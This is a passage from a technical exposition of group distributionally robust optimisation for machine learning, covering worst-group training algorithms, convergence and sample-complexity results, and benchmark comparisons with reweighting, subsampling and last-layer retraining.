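A classifier that used only the background would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. These make up about 5 per cent of the images, so its average error would be about 5 per cent, but its worst-group error would be 100 per cent.

In the validation and test sets, half of each class appears on each background, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes training settings easier to choose than with a validation set as skewed as the training data. They also divided CelebA into four groups by hair colour and gender. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

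Group DRO needs the group label of every training example, but the trained model receives only the input. It therefore cannot apply a separate rule to each group, and it can be used on a new patient whose group is unknown. The labels can be somewhat inexact. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, giving 64 groups, and group DRO still kept most of its advantage over ERM on the original four groups.

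### The training algorithm

The most direct method would find the group with the highest loss at each step and train on it. This requires a pass over all the data at every step, and the selected group can switch back and forth. An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues estimated the group losses during training and picked the group with the highest estimate, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

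The threshold formula that makes CVaR easy to train does not carry over either. For groups, it uses the excess of a group's mean loss over the threshold, and single examples give a biased estimate of this excess. With a threshold of 1.0, group A's mean loss of 0.5 has no excess, but drawing its examples one at a time gives an average excess of 1.6/8 = 0.2, all from the mislabelled example.

Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group and adjust it gradually. Each step has four parts:

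1. Choose a group $g$ uniformly at random, then draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Raise that group's weight: $q_g\leftarrow q_g\exp\big(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big)$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

Because the first part chooses groups uniformly, it draws a group with 56 images as often as one with thousands. The second part is exponentiated gradient ascent for the adversary. The derivative of $\sum_g q_gL_g$ with respect to $q_g$ is $L_g$, and the loss on the drawn example estimates it. Multiplying by an exponential keeps the weights positive. If the weights start equal, each stays proportional to $\exp(\eta_q S_g)$, where $S_g$ is the sum of the losses drawn from the group so far. A group thus gains weight relative to the others only while its losses are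 higher than theirs.

The last part is an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's weight. Averaged over the random draw, its direction is $\frac1m\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g$, which is the gradient of the weighted loss up to a constant that can be included in the step size. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches and momentum. Training time differs by less than 5 per cent from that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, because nearly all the computation goes into the loss and its gradient.

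Two updates on the ten examples show how the weights move. To keep the arithmetic simple, hold the model fixed, use each group's mean loss instead of a random example, and set $\eta_q=1$. From equal weights, the first update gives

$$q_A=\frac{0.5\,e^{0.5}}{0.5\,e^{0.5}+0.5\,e^{1.0}}\approx0.38,\qquad q_B\approx0.62.$$

| | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of group A | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
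| Weight of group B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Weight of each example in group A (ERM = 1) | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Weight of each example in group B (ERM = 1) | 2.50 | 3.11 | 3.66 |
| Weighted loss | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Each further update multiplies the ratio of group B's weight to group A's by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, and the weighted loss approaches the worst-case risk of 1.0. The mislabelled example has the same weight as its seven neighbours throughout. In real training the model changes between updates, so group B's loss falls as its weight grows. Its weight stops growing once another group has a higher loss.

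When examples are drawn at random, $\eta_q$ has to be small. At $\eta_q=1$, a single draw of the mislabelled example would raise group A's weight from 0.5 to 0.93. At $\eta_q=0.01$, the same draw would raise it only to about 0.51, and later draws of the group's ordinary examples can offset the increase.

### Convergence

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best attainable worst-group loss. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and $B_\ell$, that its gradient is never longer than $B_\nabla$, and that the parameters come from a convex set in which no vector is longer than $B_\Theta$. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters exceeds the optimum after $T$ steps. Then

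$$\mathbb E[\varepsilon_T]\;\le\;2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}.$$

The $1/\sqrt T$ rate is standard for stochastic methods of this kind and means that halving the error takes four times as many steps. The factor $m$ arises because each step samples only one of the $m$ groups. To estimate the full gradient without bias, the method has to multiply that group's contribution by $m$, which makes the estimate up to $m$ times as large. If all three constants equal 1, the bound guarantees an expected error of 0.1 after about 27,000 steps with two groups and about 153,000 with four.

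A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not cover the experiments in the same paper. Work on such problems usually aims for an approximate stationary point, where neither the model nor the adversary can gain much by a small move. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (Khan and Xu, 2026) gives a method that reaches such a point under weaker assumptions than earlier stochastic methods. The loss need only be weakly convex in the model's weights, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic term would make it convex, and it need not be concave in the adversary's variables.

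The second relaxation matters little for group DRO because the objective is already linear in the group weights. For smooth problems of this type, their method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ fresh samples, or $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon^{-4}$ gradient evaluations on a fixed dataset of $N$ examples. Both rates match the best earlier rates they list for concave problems. A stationary point may also have a much higher worst-group loss than the best model.

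### Why fixed weights may not be enough

Importance weighting is a simpler approach that fixes the group weights before training and minimises the weighted average loss. A common choice gives every group the same total weight, whatever its size.

For convex losses, the saddle point described earlier guarantees that the DRO solution is a minimiser of the weighted average of the group losses for some fixed weights. However, those weights depend on the solution. Suppose two groups have losses $\theta^2$ and $4(1-\theta)^2$. Group DRO chooses $\theta=2/3$, where both losses are about 0.44. Equal weights lead to $\theta=0.8$, where the losses are 0.64 and 0.16. The weights that give the DRO solution are 2/3 for the first group and 1/3 for the second, and finding them takes as much work as solving the DRO problem.

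Even with the right weights, minimising the weighted loss may not yield the robust solution, because other solutions can have the same weighted loss, as many order quantities did in Scarf's newsvendor problem.

For non-convex losses, there may be no weights for which minimising the weighted loss gives the DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and a single parameter between 0 and 1. The DRO solution $\theta^*$ has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Giving the first point at least as much weight as the second leads to a different solution, $\theta_1$, and giving the second point more weight leads to $\theta_2$. Both have a worst-case loss of 1.0.

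Suppose, for example, that $\theta^*$ has a loss of 0.6 on both points, while $\theta_1$ has a loss of 0 on the first and 1.0 on the second. Every weighting gives $\theta^*$ a weighted loss of 0.6. A weighting that puts at least half the weight on the first point gives $\theta_1$ at most 0.5, so minimising that weighted loss never selects $\theta^*$. If the loss were convex and $\theta_2$ had the same two losses as $\theta_1$ but swapped, the midpoint between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point, so $\theta^*$ could not have the lowest worst-case loss.

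Under regularity conditions, some weighting makes $\theta^*$ a stationary point, but not necessarily a minimum. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, equal group weights came close to group DRO on the two image datasets. On a dataset of sentence pairs, equal weights did worse than ERM, apparently because training fitted the rare group very closely at the expense of the others.

### How many samples the groups need

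The convergence bound is stated in training steps. Multi-distribution learning, a separate body of theory, concerns how much data a learner must collect to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-group loss on new examples. The learner may choose during training which group to sample next.

Take a finite class $\mathcal H$ of candidate models. Learning a single distribution to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\log|\mathcal H|/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so collecting that many from each group costs $m\log|\mathcal H|/\varepsilon^2$. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, reduced this to

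$$O\!\left(\frac{\log|\mathcal H|+m\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The number of groups now adds to the cost of learning and no longer multiplies it. With ten groups, $\log|\mathcal H|=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the totals are about 1,000,000 and 105,000, ignoring constants. They also prove a lower bound of nearly the same form, so no algorithm can do much better in general.

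Fewer samples are enough because the groups share one model. Choosing among many candidate models takes many samples, but the learner does it only once, on whichever mixture is currently hardest. Measuring a given model's loss on one group takes only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which both players use exponential weight updates. In each round, the learner needs one fresh example from the current mixture. The adversary needs one from each of the $m$ groups, but it can reuse the same $m$ examples for $m$ rounds because they do not depend on either player's current choice. Each player therefore uses about one new example per round on average.

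In general, the result of this game is a randomised predictor, which picks a model from $\mathcal H$ at random for each prediction. In the two-point example above, with the assumed losses, choosing between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ by a coin flip gives an expected loss of 0.5 on each point, which is lower than the 0.6 of the best single model. A majority vote over the models removes the randomness but may double the error, because the vote can be wrong when only half of the models, by weight, are wrong. Group DRO with convex losses needs neither randomness nor a vote, because averaging the parameters gives a single model that is at least as good as the random choice. For that case, Haghtalab and colleagues also improve on the training bound of Sagawa and colleagues by a factor of $m$.

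Most useful model classes are infinite, and theorists measure their size by the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, pointed out a gap between the known bounds for these classes. Ignoring logarithms, the lower bound was $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$, and the upper bound added the smaller of $dm/\varepsilon$ and $d/\varepsilon^4$. With $d=1{,}000$, $m=100$ groups and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the added term is 1,000,000, about nine times the rest of the bound.

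Two papers closed the gap within months. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) matched the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, using an algorithm that repeatedly runs ordinary ERM. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) came almost as close, but according to Zhang and colleagues, Peng's algorithm can take exponential time.

Zhang and colleagues also found that if the learner must output one deterministic model from the class, some problems require on the order of $dm/\varepsilon^2$ samples, as many as sampling every group equally. The saving is therefore not guaranteed in general for someone who wants to deploy a single neural network.

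Sampling on demand also takes time, because each round of data collection must wait for the results of the last. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, study how many rounds the saving requires. In their construction, some model is perfect on every group, but some groups need more samples than others. With 100 groups, one might need $d$ samples, ten might need $d/10$ each, and the rest $d/100$ each. Nobody knows in advance which groups need more.

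- In three rounds, the learner can draw $d/100$ from every group, then $d/10$ from each of the eleven it has not yet learned, then $d$ from the last. The total is about $3d$.
- In two rounds, it has to skip a stage, for example by drawing $d$ from each of the eleven, and needs at least about $11d$.
- In a single round, it must draw $d$ from every group, or $100d$ in all.

When a perfect model exists, $r$ rounds of data collection reduce the number of samples needed to roughly $dm^{c/r}/\varepsilon$, with $c$ between 1 and 2, so even a few rounds make a large difference. Without a perfect model, about $\sqrt m$ rounds are enough to reach the optimal sample size of $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$. A hospital network with 100 sites would therefore need about ten rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Earlier methods with that sample size needed more rounds as the permitted error shrank, on the order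 of $\log(m)/\varepsilon^2$ for the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues. The paper also proves that using far fewer than $\sqrt m$ rounds would require a different kind of algorithm from those in use.

Many users have only a fixed dataset. Haghtalab and colleagues adapted their method to this case by drawing more examples from the groups with higher weights. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm instead draws from all groups equally and scales the gradients. Both follow the same gradient on average, but resampling led to higher worst-group accuracy in most of the tests.

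### Private training

The choice between resampling and scaling matters more when training must protect personal data. Under differential privacy, replacing one person's record must barely change the probability of any result. The usual training method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to the sum.

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) points out that clipping can undo the group weights. After the two updates on the ten examples, each example in group B has a weight of 3.66 and each in group A has a weight of 0.34, a ratio of about 11 to 1. If every gradient has length 1 before weighting and the weighted gradients are clipped to a maximum length of 1, group B's gradients shrink to 1 while group A's stay at 0.34, so the ratio falls to about 3 to 1.

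Their algorithm, ASC, leaves the gradients unscaled and fills each batch with examples from the groups in proportion to the group weights. Sampling a small group more often would normally expose its members more, so ASC lowers a group's clipping limit as its sampling rate rises, which keeps the privacy used at each step the same. An earlier private method by Zhou and Bassily assumed groups of equal size, and its privacy guarantee depended on the size of the smallest group. ASC does not assume equal sizes, and Cairney-Leeming and colleagues report substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods without lowering average accuracy.

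Privacy still limits a group's total influence on each step roughly in proportion to its size, so larger groups can outweigh a very small one. The privacy definition also covers a person's features and label but not their group membership, which may be sensitive when the groups are demographic.

### Groups that cannot reach the same loss

Group DRO compares groups by their raw losses, which makes sense if all of them could reach about the same loss. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, consider hospital patients who have had different combinations of tests. A group with fewer tests gives the model less to go on, and its loss may stay high however much weight it receives. They therefore replace each group's loss with its excess loss, the difference between $L_g$ and the lowest loss $L_g^\star$ that the model class can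 achieve on that group:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\;\big(L_g(\theta)-L_g^\star\big).$$

Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss can change which group counts as the worst. If group A had a loss of 0.5 and could reach 0.1, while group B had a loss of 1.0 and could not get below 0.9, their excess losses would be 0.4 and 0.1, and training would concentrate on group A. The subtraction makes no difference to ERM because it only shifts the objective by a constant.

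Nobody knows $L_g^\star$ in advance, so Konti and colleagues estimate it by training separate models on each group and testing them on held-out patients. They then lower the estimate by a margin for sampling error, because an overestimate would hide part of a group's excess loss and give the group too little weight. A low excess loss guarantees patients less than a low loss does, because a group with uninformative tests can have an excess loss near zero while the model still performs badly on it. The remedy may then be to order better tests.

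## When group DRO fails to protect the worst group

Group DRO minimises the largest group loss on the training data, but its users need a low loss on new data. A large neural network can bring the loss on every training example close to zero and still have a high loss on new data.

### Networks that fit every example

A network with zero loss on all its training examples also has zero loss under every reweighting of them. It therefore minimises both the ERM and group DRO objectives, and the adversary's weights make no difference. In the ten examples, such a network would have memorised the wrong label along with the nine right ones, and both groups would have zero loss.

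Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019 when they fine-tuned ResNet50, an image classifier, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" occur mostly in contradictions, so they split the examples into six groups, by label and by whether such a word appears. The smallest group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for three training methods.

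| Training | Dataset | ERM, training set | ERM, test set | Group DRO, training set | Group DRO, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
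| | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, both methods correctly classified at least 99 per cent of the training examples in every group. They correctly classified only 41.1 per cent of new photographs of blond men, although their average accuracy on CelebA was almost 95 per cent.

A network can fit a rare group in training without learning anything useful about it. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a linear classifier that has one reliable feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. The reliable feature alone is enough to classify almost every example correctly. But ERM learns the spurious feature faster, so it uses that feature for the majority and memorises the noise in each minority example. A new minority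 example has different noise, so the classifier relies on the spurious feature and misclassifies the example.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting every training example. One way they did this was to strengthen the penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ on the size of the network's weights, raising $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Neither method could then fit every example. ERM misclassified most of the rare group, while group DRO kept accuracy there high, and this held on new images too. Stopping training after a single pass over the image data had a similar effect. On MultiNLI a stronger penalty did not help, but stopping BERT's training after three passes did.

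The 63-point gap on Waterbirds under the strong penalty overstates group DRO's advantage, because the penalty itself lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and stopping times for each method separately. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was then 91.4 per cent against ERM's 63.7 on Waterbirds, 88.9 against 47.8 on CelebA, and 77.7 against 66.4 on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's.

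Even a strong penalty leaves the smallest groups with the largest gap between training and test. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this with a group adjustment, which adds a term that depends on the group's size $n_g$:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\Big\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

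Here $\hat L_g$ is the group's average training loss, and the user chooses $C$ with validation data. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss of the group with 56 images and 0.03 to that of the largest group, which has 3,498. The adversary then favours the largest group over the group of 56 only if the largest group's training loss is at least 0.23 higher. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by 2.9 points, and from 86.7 to 87.8 per cent on CelebA. At $C=4$ the adjustment was too strong, and the larger groups did worse. In ERM the same term would only add a constant to the objective, so it would not affect training.

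### Why weights may not change the final model

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the zero-loss problem holds more generally. Its theorems cover any method that weights the training examples, including methods that change the weights during training, as long as each weight settles at a positive value.

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Suppose the inputs are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, both with target 1, and training starts from $\theta=(0,0,0)$. The second coordinate describes the background of a picture and the third describes the bird. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each input to $\theta$, so its second and third entries always stay equal. The only such vector that fits both examples is $(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The vector $(1,0,1)$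 also fits them and relies on the bird alone, but no weighting of the examples leads there, since the weights affect only how fast training reaches its end point.

Zhai and colleagues confirmed this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, group DRO and training with equal group weights all converged to the same linear model. The paper also extends the theorem to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training.

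In classification, the usual logistic loss never reaches zero, so the parameters grow without limit. For linear models, their direction settles on the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. This direction does not depend on how the examples are weighted. For example, if two inputs have equal length and lie at right angles, and the first has eight times the weight of the second, the logistic loss makes the first margin larger by at most $\log 8$, or about 2.1, which becomes negligible as both margins grow. If the loss instead falls as $1/\text{margin}$, the first margin stays twice as large as the second. One remedy that Zhai and colleagues discuss is therefore to replace the logistic loss with one that falls as a power of the margin. Another is to require larger margins for smaller groups by rescaling the model's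 outputs. A third is to collect more data or start from a better pretrained model, since the final classifier does depend on the data and the starting point.

The result still holds under a mild weight penalty. For squared loss, if the average training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, a wide network's predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. This agrees with the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, who had to raise the penalty by a factor of at least 1,000. Their penalised group DRO models still classified most training examples correctly, but a correctly classified example can have a loss well above zero.

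The theorems assume linear or extremely wide models trained without early stopping, and ordinary networks may not behave as they predict. On Waterbirds with standard settings, group DRO scored 17 points higher than ERM on the worst group, even though both fit the training set perfectly. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the difference was less than a point, as the theory predicts.

### Balancing the data and retraining one layer

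If group DRO needs careful tuning to beat ERM, methods that need less computation may do as well with the same tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tested two such methods, subsampling and resampling. Subsampling discards examples at random until all groups, or all classes, are as small as the smallest. Resampling keeps every example but draws from all groups or classes equally often. They compared these methods with group DRO and with Just Train Twice (JTT), which uses a first model's mistakes to identify the difficult examples. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

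| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, model chosen without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Classes resampled | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Classes subsampled | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 45.2 |
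| Groups resampled | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Groups subsampled | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Group DRO has the highest average because of its result on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, the methods that use group labels do not differ statistically significantly. Subsampling the groups is also about seven times faster, since it leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA images for training.

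The ERM row may be more damaging to the early case for group DRO. ERM scores 85.5 per cent on Waterbirds here, compared with 63.7 in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, who also chose their models by worst-group validation accuracy. Group DRO's lead over ERM shrinks from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA, but stays at about 10 on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues tried more combinations of settings, including the learning rate and batch size, so much of the original lead on Waterbirds and CelebA probably came from a poorly tuned baseline.

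Discarding examples can help even when reweighting them makes no difference. In the theory of Zhai and colleagues, the final model depends on which examples are in the training set, and discarding some of them changes the set. Subsampling removes the spurious correlation from the dataset, so a model can't use that correlation to fit the majority. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, balancing the groups this way lowers the worst-group error of maximum-margin linear classifiers whose features have heavy tails. Extreme points determine where such a classifier's boundary lies, and a larger group tends to have more of them.

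Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ERM often learns the right features but gives them too little weight. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them both with the usual backgrounds and with every bird on plain grey. A network trained on the usual 95 per cent correlation between bird type and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 per cent with backgrounds and 93.7 per cent without. When every waterbird in training appeared on water and every landbird on land, the figures were 38.4 and 94 per cent. Even this second network had learnt to tell the birds apart, but it relied too heavily on the background when one was present.

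Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, keeps all the layers of an ERM network except the last. It then fits a new last layer, which amounts to logistic regression, on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. They report that this matches or exceeds the best earlier methods on the usual benchmarks with far less computation. Reusing the training data for the last layer works considerably less well. One would expect this if the network has memorised the training data, since its features would then separate even the rare examples in ways that do not carry over to new ones.

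The method can't recover features that the network never learnt. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture below, where only the picture determined the correct answer. When the two were perfectly correlated, the networks relied on the digit alone and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. A new last layer still recovered much of the information about the picture when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but largely failed when it was a photograph of a car or truck.

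### Broader comparisons

The four datasets above all test whether a model copes with new proportions of known groups. Group DRO has done worse on benchmarks with a wider range of shifts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed tests models on environments absent from training, such as images in a new style, and Koh and colleagues' WILDS collects shifts from real applications, such as new hospitals. Zhai and colleagues summarise the two studies as finding that, in most cases, no robust method improved on ERM, even with early stopping. A new environment usually lies outside the set of mixtures that group DRO's guarantee covers, and the results show that real shifts often do too.

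Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared group DRO and deep feature reweighting with three methods that use explanations of a model's decisions. To make the test hard, they used very little data and an extremely strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation data. The explanation-based methods generally did better. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds training images altered just enough to change the model's answer. Labelling these images correctly exposes the spurious feature.

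Two features of the study weaken it as evidence against group DRO. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a model that ERM training had already biased, whereas group DRO is normally used from the start of training. Bender also co-invented the winning method. The finding is still plausible, because generating new images adds information about rare combinations, which reweighting five or ten existing images cannot do.

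Group DRO is now one of several strong baselines. It is worth trying when group labels are reliable and the validation set is good, especially on tasks like MultiNLI, but balanced subsampling and last-layer retraining are worth trying first because they need less compute and are often as accurate.

### Missing and wrong group labels

Labelling the groups in a large dataset is expensive, and a developer may not know which attribute matters. Rough labels can be enough. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on CelebA with inexact groups and measured a worst-group accuracy of 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent with the exact groups and 37.8 per cent for ERM.

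JTT trains without group labels. It first trains an ERM model briefly, assuming that this model will rely on the spurious correlation and misclassify examples where the correlation fails. It then copies each misclassified example several times and trains a second model on the enlarged dataset. If the losses in the ten examples are two-class cross-entropy losses, any loss above $\log 2$, or about 0.69, means a wrong answer, so the first model has misclassified the mislabelled example and both examples in group B. If each of these appears five times in the new dataset, group B's share of the data rises from 20 to 45 per cent, but the mislabelled example's share also rises, from 10 to 23 per cent. Like DRO with a divergence ball, JTT does not distinguish a wrong label from a neglected group.

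Other methods search for the groups. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL; Creager et al., 2021) takes a trained ERM model and looks for a way to split the data in two so that a single classifier is as far as possible from being the best for both parts. A robust method such as group DRO then treats the parts as groups. AGRO (Paranjape et al., 2023) trains a second network alongside the classifier to assign examples to groups so that the worst group's loss is as high as possible. Without limits on the assignment, a mislabelled example would end up in a group by itself.

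In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, JTT averaged 74.1 per cent, barely above ERM's 73.5. It beat ERM by 6.5 points on CivilComments but trailed it by 4.1 on CelebA, where JTT's results varied widely between runs. Resampling the classes, which also needs no group labels in training, averaged 76.2 per cent.

For all these figures, Idrissi and colleagues used group labels in the validation set to choose settings and stopping times. The last column of their results gives the averages when they chose models by average validation accuracy instead. Every method lost at least 10 points, and JTT lost almost 20. Group DRO averaged 65.6 per cent this way, less than the 73.5 per cent that ERM averaged with group labels in the validation set. A developer who can get only a few group labels should therefore use them for validation.

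A labelled validation set also has to contain enough examples of the rare group. If the Waterbirds validation set were a fifth the size of the training set and just as skewed, it would contain about 11 waterbirds on land, and a single image would change that group's accuracy by 9 points. Delzer and Bender found model selection unreliable for this reason. They also tried to obtain group labels automatically with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which maps the regions of each image that influenced the classifier and clusters the maps. The method had difficulty with complex features and very small groups.

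A small labelled sample can help in another way, by training a model to predict the group of each remaining example. In the probabilistic version of group DRO that Ghosal and Li introduced in 2023, each example counts towards every group in proportion to its predicted probability. If $\gamma_{ig}$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, the group's loss is

$$L_g=\frac{\sum_i\gamma_{ig}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i\gamma_{ig}}.$$

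This avoids forcing uncertain examples into one group. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, train the group predictor together with the classifier, adjusting the predictor to lower the classifier's worst-group loss on labelled validation data. A group prediction is then good if it leads to a robust classifier, even if it doesn't identify the true group.

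### A group with noisy labels

Group DRO can fail even with correct group labels if the class labels inside a group are wrong at random. When 30% of a group's class labels are flipped, even a model that knows the true answers has an expected cross-entropy loss of about 0.61, because it can't predict which labels are wrong. Group DRO may then focus on that group throughout training, although most of the group's loss cannot be removed.

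Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the losses of a noisy group $N$ and a clean group $C$ are

$$L_N=0.6+\tfrac12\theta^2,\qquad L_C=\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2.$$

The noisy group's loss is always at least 0.6 and the clean group's is at most 0.5, so the noisy group is the worst group for every $\theta$. Group DRO chooses $\theta=0$, which gives a loss of 0.6 for the noisy group and 0.5 for the clean group. At $\theta=0.5$ the losses would be 0.725 and 0.125. Choosing $\theta=0$ instead lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.125 but raises the clean group's by 0.375.

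The remedies for memorisation make this problem more likely. A large network with little regularisation can memorise the flipped labels, and the noisy group's training loss then falls to zero along with the others. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the memorisation, so the noise keeps the group's loss high.

Konti and colleagues' excess loss, which subtracts from each group's loss the lowest loss $L_g^\star$ attainable on it, removes this floor. The quantity is also known as regret. In the example, the excess losses are $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2$, and the larger of them is smallest at $\theta=0.5$. The resulting bound extends to mixtures. For a mixture $Q$ with group weights $q_g$, no model can have an expected loss below $\sum_g q_gL_g^\star$, so

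$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]-\min_{\theta'}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta';Z)]\;\le\;\sum_g q_g\big(L_g(\theta)-L_g^\star\big)\;\le\;\max_g\big(L_g(\theta)-L_g^\star\big).$$

Whatever the proportions, the model is therefore at most this far from the best model for them.

Minimising the largest regret may further reduce performance for the group that does worst in absolute terms. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. The best single direction for each of its two domains explains 90 per cent of the variance in one and 60 per cent in the other. Maximising the smaller share gives a direction that explains 36 per cent in both. Minimising the largest regret gives one that explains 54 and 24 per cent, so each domain is 36 points below its own best.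 The choice between the two objectives depends on whether the second domain's lower maximum is a fixed limit or a disadvantage the method should make up for.

In principal component analysis, a standard matrix calculation gives each domain's best result. For neural networks, that result has to be estimated by training extra models, as Konti and colleagues do, and the estimates are least certain for the small groups that most need protection. In the example above, if the estimate for the noisy group is 0.1 too low, minimising the largest estimated excess loss gives $\theta=0.4$, with losses of 0.68 and 0.18, which is part of the way back to the group DRO solution. If the estimate is 0.1 too high, the result is $\theta=0.6$, and the noisy group's loss rises to 0.78. Testing the extra models on held-out data is especially important because a network trained on the noisy group alone could memorise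 its labels and make a loss of zero seem possible.

### Weights that collapse onto one group

In the two-group example, the noisy group's weight keeps growing because its loss is always higher. Even at $\theta=0$, where the losses differ by only 0.1, a weight step of 0.01 doubles the ratio of its weight to the clean group's about every 700 updates. Eventually the clean group has almost no influence on the model. This is the correct solution of the group DRO problem, but with a small or noisy group it can mean training on a handful of unrepresentative examples.

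A common remedy penalises the adversary for moving away from equal weights. In the form that Shen and colleagues use, with the penalty's strength written as $\tau$ and $m$ groups, the adversary solves

$$\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\;\sum_g q_gL_g-\frac\tau2\sum_g\Big(q_g-\frac1m\Big)^2.$$

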